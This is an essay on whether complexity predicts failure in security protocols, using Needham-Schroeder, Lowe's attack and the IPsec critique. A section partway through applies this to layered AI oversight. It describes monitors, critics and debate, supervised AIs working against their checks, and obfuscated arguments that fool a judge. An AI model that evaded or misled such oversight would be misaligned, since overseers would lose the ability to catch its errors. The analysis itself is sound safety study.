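# Design complexity as a predictor of failure in security protocols, and what it implies for layered AI oversight

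## Security protocols, complexity and formal analysis: the basics

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets two or more parties reach a goal, such as proving identity or agreeing on a secret key, despite an attacker on the network. Web browsers run one with every shop and bank they contact, and payment cards run one with the till. Security engineers have long said that complex protocols fail more often than simple ones. This claim is hard to test because "complex" and "fail" each have several meanings, and people often use evidence for one meaning to support another.

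A car key fob is about the smallest example of a security protocol. The first remote fobs broadcast a fixed code, which a thief could record and replay. The chapter *Protocols* in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering dates the first commercial recorders to about 1995. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, describes a three-message fix. The fob sends the car's identifier, so that only that car reacts. The car picks a random number, encrypts it with a key it shares with the fob, and sends the result. The fob decrypts it and sends the number back. An old recording is useless because the car picks a new number each time. Engineers call such a number a nonce, for "number used once", and the parties (here the car and the fob) principals.

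Analysts usually assume that an attacker controls the network. Dolev and Yao (1983) described a saboteur who can obtain any message in transit and is also a legitimate user, able to start a conversation with any other user. The modern Dolev-Yao attacker can copy, reroute, delete or invent messages, but cannot break the encryption or guess a nonce. Because this attacker can delete every message, analysts cannot prove that a protocol will finish. They can only hope to prove that nothing bad has happened if it does.

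A protocol fails when a stated property does not hold. The simplest such property is secrecy, which means the attacker never learns a value that should stay secret. Authentication concerns what A can conclude about B after finishing a run of the protocol, apparently with B. It comes in grades, which *Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) takes from earlier work by Gavin Lowe.

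- Aliveness requires only that B has run the protocol at some time.
- Weak agreement requires that B did so believing the other party was A.
- Non-injective agreement adds that both used the same data. In symbols, end(A, B, t, i) ⇒ ∃j: start(B, A, t, j), where t is the data and i and j are moments in time.
- Injective agreement adds that B started before A finished, and that no other finished run relies on the same t.

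The old fixed-code fob passes the first three tests even when a thief replays the code, since the owner's fob did once send that code to that car. But it fails injective agreement, because the car has opened twice for one press of the button. Whether a protocol is broken therefore depends on which property its designers meant it to have.

### Design, specification and code

A design flaw is a fault in the protocol as specified, so every faithful implementation contains it. *Protocols* describes an early prepayment electricity meter in South Africa that checked only that each token differed from the previous one, so customers could get unlimited electricity by alternating two cheap tokens. An implementation flaw is a fault in the code that carries out a protocol. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, which let outsiders read the private memory of web servers, came from a missing length check in the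 OpenSSL library.

Programmers implement a protocol from a written specification, which may be unclear. The 1981 standard for TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic, contained a diagram and a worked example that contradicted each other on which reply to send. The correction came in 1989, as Basin, Foster and colleagues (2025) recount in *It Takes a Village*. Such gaps remain common. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) reports 60 places where a mobile-network specification leaves a question open and two independent implementations handle it differently. In 32 of them, the two implementations take conflicting actions, such as one accepting what the other rejects.

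Assigning a failure to one of these categories takes judgement. Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Drafts*, re-examined 52 known vulnerabilities in RPKI, the system that certifies who may announce which Internet addresses. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed developers, but Jacobsen and colleagues traced 24 of the 52 to the standards documents. Failures can also arise after the code is finished. Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, note that operators may leave a complicated security feature switched off, in which case it gives no protection even if its design is sound.

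Most of the available numbers concern code rather than protocols. Researchers usually count CVEs, the entries in a public list of known software vulnerabilities, and *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) observes that these entries attach mainly to implemented products. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) classified the CVEs of widely used cryptographic libraries and found that 37.2% concerned memory safety and only 27.2% concerned cryptography. Such a count reflects how programmers handle memory in C at least as much as it reflects the protocols.

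A complicated design could plausibly lead to more coding errors, because it needs a longer specification, which takes more code to implement, which leaves more room for mistakes. But each of these steps is an assumption. A team can write careless code for a simple protocol or flawless code for a broken one, so evidence about code is only indirect evidence about design, and vice versa.

### Measuring complexity

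Design complexity is how much there is to get right in a design's messages, options, states and interacting parts. Code complexity refers to measurements of source code. None of the usual measures fully captures either.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Transmissions in one normal run | The content of each message; runs that overlap |
| Options | Choices of version, cipher or mode | Which combinations people use, and which interact |
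| States | Situations a party can be in between messages | Anything the analyst lumped into one state |
| Specification length | Pages or documents | Repetition, and rules that the text omits |
| Lines of code | Source lines | How hard each line is to get right |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Independent paths through the code | Long unbranched stretches, data, nesting |

The number of messages in a protocol is easy to count but is a poor measure of its complexity. The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol of 1978 has only three in its best-known form, yet experts trusted it for most of two decades before a software tool exposed a flaw. Counting options understates complexity, since ten independent on/off choices allow 1,024 configurations. The length of the Wi-Fi standard, over 3,500 pages according to Basin and colleagues, surely reflects some complexity, but a longer specification can also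 be a better one, because removing an ambiguity usually adds text.

Lines of code, as Watson and McCabe (1996) note in *Structured Testing*, vary with the programming language, the programmer's style and the layout of the text. Cyclomatic complexity avoids that problem. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, drew a program as a graph, with blocks of code as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges, and defined

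v = e − n + 2p

where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate routines. Here is a function that a car might use to judge the fob's answer:

```
if reply != number_sent:
    return "stay locked"
if seconds_waited > 2:
    return "stay locked"
return "open"
```

The graph has two tests, three results and one common exit, so n = 6. Each test has two outgoing edges and each result has one, so e = 4 + 3 = 7. With one routine, v = 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. McCabe also proved that counting the conditions and adding one gives the same value, here 2 + 1 = 3.

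Adding a hundred lines of unbranched arithmetic to this function would leave the score at 3. Deleting the time limit would lower the score to 2 but weaken the lock. McCabe intended the score as a guide to how many paths a tester should try, and it does not measure whether the function checks the right things. In *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, Shepperd (1988) also objected that the measure ignores how deeply decisions nest and can rise when a programmer splits a program into simpler pieces. Shepperd concluded that, for a large class of software, it is merely a proxy for lines of code. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports a close relationship between the two in one software library, where executable lines came to about 3.96 times cyclomatic complexity and that single ratio accounted for over 92% of the variation.

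### What it would take for complexity to predict failure

A correlation is the least one could ask for: designs that score higher on some measure, fixed in advance, should fail more often. That needs a comparison with the base rate, meaning how often designs fail regardless of complexity. Suppose that nine complex protocols in ten turn out to have a flaw. This sounds damning until one learns that eight simple ones in ten do as well. (The figures are invented, but collections of famous failures invite exactly this mistake, because nobody collects the simple protocols that worked.)

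Size is the next difficulty, because a large program has more faults than a small one even if every line is equally risky, and nearly every complexity measure grows with size. The standard remedy is partial correlation, which estimates how strongly a measure and an outcome are related after removing the effect of size. In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 52 candidate measures on 118 components of programs built around language models. Only ten were still significantly correlated with maintenance effort after the researchers controlled for code size, and the correlation for cyclomatic complexity fell to 0.06, close to zero. The study measured maintenance effort rather than security, so it does not settle whether complexity predicts vulnerabilities, but it shows that size can account for much of an apparent complexity effect.

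A raw count of flaws may also measure how much scrutiny a protocol gets, because researchers study the protocols that everybody uses, and those tend to be the elaborate ones. Reporting habits distort the count further. Between 2010 and 2020, Blessing and colleagues found 153 CVEs for OpenSSL and one for BoringSSL, a library derived from it. This is unlikely to mean that BoringSSL is 153 times safer, and the researchers excluded it from their main comparison because it had too few entries. Duplicate entries also inflate the count. When Jacobsen and colleagues merged RPKI entries with the same underlying cause, 40 CVEs became 32.

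Samples of protocol designs are also small, because a protocol counts as one case however many people use it. Statistics on designs will therefore probably never be as reliable as statistics on code.

### How formal analysis works

For most of the field's history, experts reviewed protocols informally, reading and discussing a design without a mathematical model of it. Formal analysis checks such a model against precisely stated properties, usually with software. There are two main kinds of formal analysis.

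Symbolic tools search for attacks. Tamarin and ProVerif are the best known, and both treat messages as expressions and encryption as a set of equations. A typical one is

adec(aenc(m, pk(sk)), sk) = m

which means that decrypting with the secret key sk recovers a message m that somebody encrypted with the matching public key. Without sk the equation does not apply and the attacker gets nothing. This is how the model makes encryption perfect.

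In Tamarin, the user then writes a rule for each step of the protocol. One rule might take a fresh random key and a server's public key as inputs, and produce an encrypted message on the network and a client waiting for the reply. To check that the key stays secret, Tamarin assumes a run in which the client has set up the key and the attacker knows it. It then works through the ways such a run could have come about, splitting them into cases. If any case ends in a complete run without contradiction, that run shows the attack step by step. If every case ends in contradiction, the key stays secret for any number of users and sessions.

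The search may also never end, because the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every instance of it. When it doesn't end, experts have to supply hints or intermediate results, or simplify the model. Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026) say in *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* that this work can take up to several months for a large protocol. They also trained a neural network to choose Tamarin's next step, and on their 16 case studies it found more proofs without human help than the standard search did.

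ProVerif translates the protocol into rules of the form "if the attacker knows X, the attacker can also learn Y", and checks whether these rules let the attacker learn the secret. It is more automatic than Tamarin, but weaker on protocols whose participants store records that change between messages.

With a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI system supplies the proof and the software checks every step. In Lean, a statement is a "type", a proof is an expression belonging to that type, and a small core program called the kernel verifies that it belongs. The reader has to trust the kernel and read the statement carefully, but need not trust whoever wrote the proof. For a protocol, one can define the possible histories step by step. The empty history is possible, and adding any legitimate step, or any forgery the attacker could make, to a possible history gives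 another possible history. The proof then shows that secrecy holds at the start and that no single step can destroy it. Paulson's own proofs, in Isabelle, took this form.

Proof assistants can express almost any mathematics, including the probabilities and computing effort that a purely symbolic model leaves out. However, *The Matrix Reloaded* (2024), an analysis of a messaging system, notes that building a protocol model in a prover of this general type usually takes much longer than in a symbolic tool.

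A positive result from either kind of analysis means that a specific property holds in a specific model against a specific attacker. It does not show whether the model matches the specification, whether the real encryption is as strong as the ideal one, or whether the code follows the design. Paulson, for example, proved a protocol correct after replacing its unusual scrambling step with ordinary encryption, because the scrambling looked like a detail. With the real step in place, any dishonest participant could obtain every session key from that run.

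A proof may also establish the wrong property. Many newer cars unlock when the fob comes near, and thieves responded with devices that relay the radio signals between the car and a fob inside the owner's house. Every message is genuine, so a proof that only the right fob can answer the car's challenge would still hold, but it would not show that the fob is nearby.

Reported attacks need checking too. *AgentRFC* (2026), which analyses protocols for AI agents, has separate categories for findings that come from an unsupported assumption in the model and for cases where the source documents do not determine what should happen. An attack is still the easier result to check, because someone can try it on a test system.

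### Why ask this about AI oversight

Layered oversight means supervising an AI system with several checks, such as monitors, critics and human reviewers, so that one may catch what another misses. For example, one model might watch an agent's actions while a second criticises its finished work, and people read whatever either model flags. Such a system has messages, options and states, and the AI it supervises may work against it, so the security engineers' warning seems to apply: each added layer is one more thing to get right. An added layer may also contribute less than it appears to if the checks are prone to common-cause failure, in which several fail together for the same reason. The complexity of such a system is harder to measure than that of ordinary software, because much of its logic is in written prompts. Xu and colleagues describe two components with almost the same amount of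 code. The one with far more prompt logic needed three times as many bug fixes.

Debate is an oversight scheme in which two AI systems argue over a claim and a weaker judge decides. Its proponents hope that a judge who could not assess the claim alone can still follow the dispute, because an honest debater will point to the flaw in a dishonest case. Debate closely resembles a security protocol, with a fixed exchange of messages, a goal, and a participant who may be lying. Researchers have proved theorems about versions of it, and like protocol proofs, those theorems depend on their assumptions. The best-known worry is the obfuscated argument, a false argument split into so many plausible steps that an equally able opponent cannot find the wrong one. Another difficulty is that protocol analysts can write down in one line what decryption does, but nobody can yet do that for a language model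 or a human judge.

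## 1978 to 1999: short protocols that experts trusted and tools broke

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed several protocols by which two machines could prove their identities over a network that an attacker might control. One of them relied on public-key encryption, then a new idea. The full protocol has seven steps. Four of them only fetch public keys from a server, and the parties can skip those if they already hold each other's keys. That leaves three messages:

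```
1.  A → B:  {Na, A}Kb
2.  B → A:  {Na, Nb}Ka
3.  A → B:  {Nb}Kb
```

Braces mark encryption, Ka and Kb are the public keys of A and B, and Na and Nb are nonces that A and B choose for this run.

The informal argument for the protocol is short. Only B can decrypt message 1, so when Na comes back, A concludes that B must have answered. B concludes the same about A when Nb comes back, because only A can decrypt message 2. Since both nonces are new, neither answer can have been replayed from an earlier run.

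Needham and Schroeder thanked eight readers by name for careful comments on their drafts, including Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the first practical public-key system. Needham and Schroeder closed the paper by warning that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation", and asked for techniques to verify them. Message 2 above contains no name, even though they explained, for a related protocol that uses shared keys, that the server's reply to A has to include B's name so that an intruder can't divert A to somebody else.

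Experts did find a different weakness fairly quickly by reading the protocol. In 1981 Denning and Sacco pointed out that an attacker who had obtained an old key could exploit it indefinitely, because nothing in the key-delivery messages showed that they were recent. Needham and Schroeder accepted the problem, and *Authentication Revisited* discussed a solution. This scrutiny left the three core messages unchanged.

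### The proof in the BAN logic

In 1990 Burrows, Abadi and Needham published *A Logic of Authentication*, which presents a formal system for working out what each party to a protocol is entitled to believe. To use the system, now called BAN logic after their initials, the analyst rewrites each message in an "idealised" form that spells out what the sender means by it, lists the parties' initial beliefs, and then applies a handful of rules.

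- If P believes that Y is a secret shared only with Q, and P receives a statement X combined with Y, then P may believe that Q once said X.
- If P also believes that the statement is fresh, P may believe that Q still holds X to be true.

In the idealised version of message 3, A sends B the statement "Na is a secret shared by A and B", combined with Nb as proof of origin. B starts out believing that Nb is fresh and is a secret shared only with A. The first rule lets B believe that A said the statement, and the second lets B believe that A believes it now. The same reasoning, applied to message 2, gives A the matching belief about B. These were the conclusions the protocol's users wanted.

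The logic did reveal one problem, the use of old keys. To complete the proof, Burrows and colleagues had to assume that each party believes the message delivering the other's public key is fresh. They called this assumption surprising and identified it as a weakness.

However, Burrows and colleagues had also supplied the initial belief that only A and B would know Nb, and the content of the idealised messages, themselves. The real message 3 contains only Nb, while the idealised one names both parties. They justified the additions by arguing that A would not send the message without holding the belief. They also said plainly that the logic did not deal with untrustworthy participants or the unauthorised release of secrets.

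### Lowe's attack and his repair

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered an intruder, I, who is also an ordinary user of the network. A starts a normal run with I. The intruder uses that run to open a second one with B while posing as A. Below, a and b label the two runs, and I(A) means I posing as A.

```
a.1  A → I:     {Na, A}Ki
b.1  I(A) → B:  {Na, A}Kb
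b.2  B → I(A):  {Na, Nb}Ka
a.2  I → A:     {Na, Nb}Ka
a.3  A → I:     {Nb}Ki
b.3  I(A) → B:  {Nb}Kb
```

I decrypts A's first message and encrypts its contents again for B. The intruder cannot read B's reply, but A can, and A is waiting for a message of exactly this form from I. So I forwards the reply unchanged, and A decrypts it and sends Nb back encrypted under I's key. This lets I complete the run with B, who believes that A has just set up a session, although A has never tried to contact B.

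In the grades of authentication introduced earlier, B gets aliveness, because A has run the protocol, but not weak agreement, because A ran it with someone else. The practical damage depends on how the two nonces are used afterwards. Burrows and colleagues had suggested using them as proof of origin in later messages. Lowe pointed out that if B is a bank, the intruder I could then quote both nonces in a request to transfer £1,000 from A's account to I's.

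The attack also shows where the BAN proof went wrong. B's initial belief about Nb is false in this run, because A gives Nb to the intruder. When A sends Nb, A means that Na is a secret shared with I, but the idealised message means something else. Meadows, in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, attributes the failure to the assumption that participants do not divulge secrets. Lowe later called the proof incorrect, which is a little harsh because the derivation follows the rules, although it starts from a belief that a dishonest participant can make false.

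Lowe's repair adds one name to the second message:

```
2.  B → A:  {B, Na, Nb}Ka
```

If I now forwards B's reply, A finds the name B where it expects I and stops. The change follows a design rule that Abadi and Needham had published in 1994, that a message should name a participant whenever its meaning depends on who that participant is.

This repair fits poorly with the idea that complexity predicts failure, because the safe version is slightly more complex than the broken one by any count of its contents. The protocol still has three messages, but it now has six encrypted items instead of five, and A has one more check to perform.

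### A search of a small system, and a theorem about large ones

Lowe's 1995 article presents the attack through reasoning and mentions no software, but Meadows credits the discovery to FDR, a model checker. A model checker is a program that explores every state a described system can reach. Lowe set out the method in 1996 in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*. FDR takes a description of the system and a description of the permitted behaviour, and checks that every sequence of events possible in the system is also permitted.

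Lowe's tiny model had one initiator, A, and one responder, B, each with a single nonce and so limited to a single run. The intruder had one name, one key and one nonce. Lowe recorded its state as the nonces it had learned plus the encrypted messages it had seen but could not read. At any point the intruder could overhear or block a message, compose a new one from nonces it knew, or replay an encrypted one it could not read.

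Lowe then wrote down two requirements. A may finish a run with B only if B has taken part in a run with A, and B may finish a run with A only if A has taken part in a run with B. FDR confirmed the first requirement but found a violation of the second. It returned the attack above as a sequence of eight events, after which B could accept a session that A had never started. With the repaired message in the model, FDR found no violation of either requirement.

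Finding no attack in such a small system is weak evidence by itself that the protocol is secure. An attack might need three overlapping runs, or two intruders working together, and the model included neither. Lowe therefore proved by hand that if an attack on the repaired protocol existed in a system of any size, one would also exist in the small system.

The proof depends on a lemma about nonce challenges. Suppose an honest participant sends a new nonce inside an encrypted message, and the intruder returns the right answer. The intruder cannot have guessed the nonce, so either it could get the answer directly from that message, or it replayed the encrypted part at the same position in another run and learned what it needed from a later message of that run.

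An intruder trying to fool B cannot read B's message {B, Na, Nb}Ka, so must replay it as message 2 of another run. A must be the initiator of that run, because nobody else can decrypt the message. Because the message contains B's name, A will accept it only in a run that A believes to be with B. A was therefore trying to talk to B, and B has made no mistake. The last step fails in the original protocol because message 2 does not contain B's name, so A could have been trying to talk to anyone, including the intruder.

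The same lemma shows that an attack on A would need at most one additional run, with B as responder, and the FDR search had already covered that case. Allowing several intruders adds no new attacks, because any attack they could carry out still works when all their names, keys and nonces are replaced with those of a single intruder.

Lowe acknowledged that the theorem assumes an intruder who cannot guess keys or alter an encrypted message before replaying it. Cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages piece by piece, can let an attacker cut one encrypted message into several valid ones, and Lowe said the proof does not hold in that case.

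### A second tool

Meadows, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, analyzed the same protocol with the NRL Protocol Analyzer, a tool built for this purpose. It starts from a bad outcome, such as B accepting a session that A never opened, and searches backwards for ways it could have happened. It places no limit on the number of protocol runs. Meadows wrote the model before seeing Lowe's, and it was broader. It included the requests for public keys and the possibility that old nonces leak, and Meadows did not assume that a participant can tell a name from a nonce.

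The Analyzer reproduced Lowe's attack and found several more, all of which depend on a participant mistaking one kind of data for another. In one, A takes B's nonce for the name of an unknown user and asks the server for that user's public key. The request is not encrypted, so the intruder can read the nonce. Another, which Meadows called "rather quaint", works only if A is trying to communicate with itself.

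Researchers disagree about how seriously to take such attacks. Paulson complained that the security community rewards new attacks, which encourages researchers to report impossible ones, such as those that depend on fitting two nonces into a field with room for one. Meadows agreed that proper formatting usually prevents this type of confusion, but thought the findings were useful for showing where the formatting has to be unambiguous. That seems a fair use for them, but they should not count as equal to Lowe's attack, which works however carefully programmers format the messages.

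The backward search ran out of computer resources on the original protocol, but on the repaired one it finished and found no attacks, even when participants could not distinguish names from nonces. The added name also made the messages easier to tell apart. Previously, messages 1 and 2 each contained two items, so a participant could mistake one for the other. After the repair, the three messages contain two, three and one items, respectively.

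For a direct comparison, Meadows also analysed a version of the repaired protocol close to Lowe's own model.

| | FDR, used by Lowe | NRL Protocol Analyzer, used by Meadows |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of search | Forward from the start | Backward from a bad outcome |
| Runs covered | One each for A and B, extended by a hand proof | Any number |
| States, checking A's guarantee | 251 | 57 |
| States, checking B's guarantee | 251 | 128 |
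| Time | About 30 seconds per check | Under 2 minutes and about 4½ minutes |

Lowe's and Meadows's results agree, which is better evidence than either result alone. Lowe's theorem was an informal proof by one person, and hand proofs about protocols had been wrong before. Meadows reached the same verdict by a different method that did not rely on the theorem. Both analyses assumed unbreakable encryption, so their agreement does not test that assumption.

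### Design flaw or changed requirement?

Needham did not accept that the protocol was broken. Paulson, who knew him, recalls that he and other senior security researchers were "jolly annoyed" by the claim. The defence is that the attack requires A to open a session with a crook. In the 1978 paper, the intruder controls every communication path but does not have a legitimate user's identity, and the stated aim is to serve "principals that choose to communicate securely". Five years later, Dolev and Yao introduced the attacker who is also a user. According to Paulson, the protocol does what its designers intended, and almost nobody noticed that they had stated their assumptions.

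This is a good defence of Needham and Schroeder but a less convincing one of their protocol, for two reasons from their own work. First, the 1978 paper includes a section on digital signatures, which guard against a sender who later denies sending a message or a recipient who alters it. Needham and Schroeder therefore expected some users of a large network to be dishonest, at least where signatures were concerned.

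The second reason is in the BAN paper. When Burrows, Abadi and Needham examined a draft of X.509, an international standard, they found that an intruder could get A to start a run with the intruder and use A's answer to impersonate A to B. (The attack worked only if B skipped an optional timestamp check.) They treated this as a flaw in the standard and suggested adding B's name to the last message. So by 1990 Needham was willing to treat an attack by a dishonest partner as a flaw in someone else's protocol. All three missed the similar attack on Needham's own protocol, which the same paper analyses just before X.509.

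*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) offers a way to state the disagreement more precisely. It computes the smallest sets of trust assumptions that are sufficient for a protocol to meet a given goal. For every attack, it lists the assumptions that would each rule that attack out. A set is sufficient if it includes at least one assumption from every list.

They illustrate this with a protocol in which B sends a nonce and A returns it with both their names, signed with A's secret key. The three possible assumptions are that A's key is safe, that B's key is safe, and that the nonce is new. A forger who has stolen A's key can answer for A, so the goal depends on A's key being safe. It also depends on the nonce being new, because an attacker who has recorded an old answer can replay it if B repeats a nonce. It doesn't depend on B's key.

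Mittal and Thakkar also found that the original Needham-Schroeder protocol meets its goal under certain assumptions about the communication channels, in a model with one instance of each role. This partly supports Needham's side, since the protocol is sound in some settings. But anyone using it has to know which settings those are, and its readers didn't know for most of two decades.

On balance, the weakness counts as a design flaw on any network whose users may include a criminal, which describes nearly every network large enough to need such a protocol. Mittal and Thakkar recount that in 2005 researchers found a similar weakness in PKINIT, an already widely deployed extension of the Kerberos login system. An insider could relay another user's request under the insider's own identity and learn the session keys.

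### How often short protocols fail

One protocol is not enough to estimate a failure rate, especially one that is famous partly because it failed. Tools like FDR made it practical to examine protocols in bulk, and Donovan, Norris and Lowe (1999) examined a whole library of them in *Analyzing a Library of Security Protocols using Casper and FDR*. The usual collection for such work is the Clark-Jacob library of published authentication protocols, most of which are a few messages long. Hutter and Monroy (2013), in *Strand-Based Approach to Patch Security Protocols*, report that it contains 50 protocols, 26 of which have known faults.

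A failure rate of 52% is high for designs that fit on a few lines each, but it is a rough figure. Even for a random sample of 50 short protocols, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 66%, and this sample is not random. Collections tend to pick up famous failures, which raises the rate. Counting attacks of the kind Paulson objects to also raises it; he recalls a student whose implausible attack had entered a database that researchers use to evaluate their tools. The rate could also be too low, because a protocol with no known fault may have one that nobody has found, as the Needham-Schroeder protocol did until 1995.

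The library also cannot show that complexity is harmless, because it contains hardly any complex protocols for comparison. But its short protocols failed so often (26 of 50) that a matching group of 50 complex ones would need at least 36 failures before a standard statistical test, at the usual 5% level, could tell the two rates apart.

These short designs often fail because a message does not make clear which run, step or participants it belongs to, so an attacker can use it somewhere else. Hutter and Monroy built a program called Shrimp to repair faults of this kind. It compares an attack with a normal run, finds where they diverge and proposes a change, often adding information to one message. They report that it repaired every faulty protocol they tried, though they tested it on the replay attacks it was designed for. Like Lowe's repair, these fixes usually make the protocol a little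 longer.

A designer can therefore keep a protocol down to three messages and still get it wrong. Burrows and colleagues noted in 1990 that authentication protocols have few messages but that the interactions between them can be complex. In the FDR analysis, even three messages, two honest participants with one run each and a single intruder produced 251 states. Someone who reads the protocol in its intended order sees only a handful of them.

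## 1999 to 2010: IPsec and the claim that complexity is the worst enemy of security

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, makes the best-known case for simple designs. It appeared three years before the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which Michael Schroeder also helped to design. Designers had no complete method for keeping flaws out, so the tutorial offered them eight principles. One of these, economy of mechanism, is to keep a design as simple and small as possible. Normal use will not reveal a fault that lets the wrong person in, because normal users don't try to get in where they shouldn't. Somebody therefore has to search for such faults line by line, which is feasible only if there isn't too much to read.

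This is advice on making review possible, not a prediction of how often complex systems fail. The cryptographer Schneier (1999) went further in *A Plea for Simplicity*, writing that "the worst enemy of security is complexity". He attributed the security bugs in operating systems, applications and network hardware directly to complexity, and predicted that security would get worse as systems became more complex. The essay is a short magazine column and contains no data; statistical tests of the claim came later. Schneier and Vance (2025) were still recommending the slogan to researchers 25 years on, in *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*.

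Ferguson and Schneier's *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec* makes the full argument in a review of one standard. It examines the 1998 version of IPsec, a set of protocols that protect Internet traffic packet by packet, whatever program sent it. Companies use IPsec mainly to link offices and travelling staff over the public Internet.

### The overlapping options

An Internet packet has a header, which holds the addresses, and a payload. IPsec has two protocols for protecting packets. AH adds a message authentication code, or MAC, a short tag that only someone with the right key can compute. The tag shows that nobody has altered the payload or most of the header. ESP can encrypt the payload, authenticate it with a MAC, or do both. Each protocol has two modes. Transport mode leaves the original header in place, while tunnel mode wraps the whole packet inside a new one. The communicating computers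 use a separate protocol, IKE, to agree on keys.

Two machines that only need to authenticate their packets can therefore do it in four ways, using AH or ESP in either mode. Ferguson and Schneier considered the differences in function and performance minor. They recommended removing three things.

- Transport mode, because tunnel mode can do everything it does. Tunnel mode makes packets longer by carrying two headers, but a one-bit flag could mark the fields that are identical in both, so that the sender could leave out the copies.
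- AH, because ESP in tunnel mode already authenticates the original header. AH also has to know which header fields legitimately change on the way, which ties it to the details of another protocol.
- Encryption without authentication. Many administrators know only that their network needs "encryption", so they would probably choose this setting and believe themselves safe.

A single application of AH or ESP can take eight forms: AH in two modes, and ESP in two modes with encryption, authentication or both. These cuts would leave two.

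Ferguson and Schneier blamed the committee that wrote the standard. Committee members want different features, and the easiest compromise is to include them all as options. Ferguson and Schneier contrasted this with the contest that NIST, the US standards agency, was then running for a new encryption algorithm, in which small teams each submitted a complete design and the agency only had to choose one. Gutmann (2008), in *Strength in Complexity?*, similarly wrote that protocols become elaborate because delegates from different companies insist on different additions, even though nobody thinks these improve security. Gutmann added that even this didn't really explain IKE.

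### The counting argument

Ferguson and Schneier named their rule the Complexity Trap and anticipated the objection that many simple systems have critical flaws. They replied that failures in simple systems are easy to avoid and often easy to fix, and that they happen because people fail to apply what they know. The flaw in the Needham-Schroeder protocol was easy to fix, by adding one name, but it was not easy to avoid, since experts read the protocol for 17 years before anyone pointed it out.

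Their main argument starts from the limits of testing. Programmers find ordinary bugs by running a program and correcting what goes wrong, but a program with a security flaw may still do everything its users ask. Experts therefore have to review the design by hand, which is slow and expensive. Every new option gives them more to review, and an attacker needs only one weakness.

To show how fast the work grows, Ferguson and Schneier considered a system with n options, each offering two choices. Such a system has 2ⁿ configurations and n(n−1)/2 pairs of options that might interact unexpectedly. With ten options, it has the 1,024 configurations mentioned earlier and (10 × 9)/2 = 45 pairs.

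| Yes-or-no options | Pairs of options | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 55 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

Testers looking for ordinary bugs can try every pair of settings of ten options with only six well-chosen configurations. If Ferguson and Schneier are right about testing, security reviewers can't use this shortcut, because running a configuration does not reveal whether it is secure.

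However, the table shows only how many things there are to check. Estimating the number of flaws also requires the probability that a given pair interacts badly. Ferguson and Schneier expected the number of weaknesses to grow very rapidly but did not estimate this probability. With 45 pairs, a probability of one in ten would produce an average of 4.5 flaws, while one in a thousand would produce an average of 0.045, so most systems of this size would have none.

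Many pairs of options also cannot interact. Ferguson and Schneier acknowledged that options in separate layers with a clean interface between them may not affect each other, but added that most real systems are not so cleanly separated. Splitting ten options into two modules of five that do not interact leaves 20 pairs to check instead of 45, and 64 configurations instead of 1,024.

A single flaw may account for a large number of insecure configurations. If one setting of one option is insecure by itself, half of the 1,024 configurations are insecure, and removing that setting eliminates all of them.

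The flaws that Ferguson and Schneier found in IKE illustrate both possibilities. One came from having options. The two parties negotiated which algorithms to use, but the values that authenticated the exchange left out the responder's choice, so an attacker could change it to a weaker one. The other flaw was that the two parties computed their authentication values by symmetrical formulas, so a dishonest responder could pass as the initiator by returning the initiator's own value. This flaw resembles the missing name in the Needham-Schroeder protocol and could occur in a protocol with no options.

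### A verdict that fits the theory poorly

Ferguson and Schneier called IPsec "a great disappointment" and judged it too complex to be secure. They predicted that no IPsec system would provide a high level of security. They also said that it was probably the best protocol of its kind available, and that the alternatives they had examined, including PPTP, fell further short of their goals.

This ranking is a problem for the Complexity Trap. If complexity were the main factor in security, we would expect the lower-ranked rivals to be more complex than IPsec, but the evaluation doesn't compare their complexity. It also doesn't compare IPsec with a simpler protocol that succeeded. The evaluation presents a fairly persuasive expert case against one design, but almost no evidence about complexity in general.

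### The reply from the designers' side

Stephen Kent, who co-wrote the main IPsec documents, responded to a February 1999 draft of the evaluation by writing comments into its text. (The file's properties list Kent as the comments' author, and the writer uses "we" when discussing the standards group's decisions.) His general objection was that a protocol is too complex only if a simpler one would meet the same requirements, so critics should state the requirements and produce the simpler protocol. He also defended many of the options individually.

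| Critics' proposal | Kent's reply |
|---|---|
| Remove transport mode | The modes serve different needs: gateways must have tunnel mode, while two end machines rarely use it |
| Remove AH | A gateway at the edge of a site can use AH to control outgoing packets without being able to read them |
| Make ESP always authenticate | The tag takes 12 bytes, which matters for voice packets over radio, and a higher layer may already authenticate the data |
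| Authenticate first, then encrypt | The existing order lets a receiver discard forged packets without decrypting them |
| Offer administrators fewer policy choices | Customers want fine control over which traffic may pass, and often use IPsec mainly for that |
| Make each secure connection two-way | Video broadcasts and time signals go only one way |

Several of these replies describe real uses that the critics had not considered, so the critics' claim that IPsec could be simplified without any loss was too strong. But an option can be useful and still not be worth including. Kent conceded that ESP could do the gateway's job in place of AH, with some extra bandwidth and processing, and that people seldom used AH and ESP together in transport mode.

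Kent also noticed that some of the critics' own proposals would add complexity. Their draft suggested a second, very short tag so that receivers could discard forgeries quickly, and asked for replay protection to be available when administrators set keys by hand. Neither suggestion is in the published evaluation.

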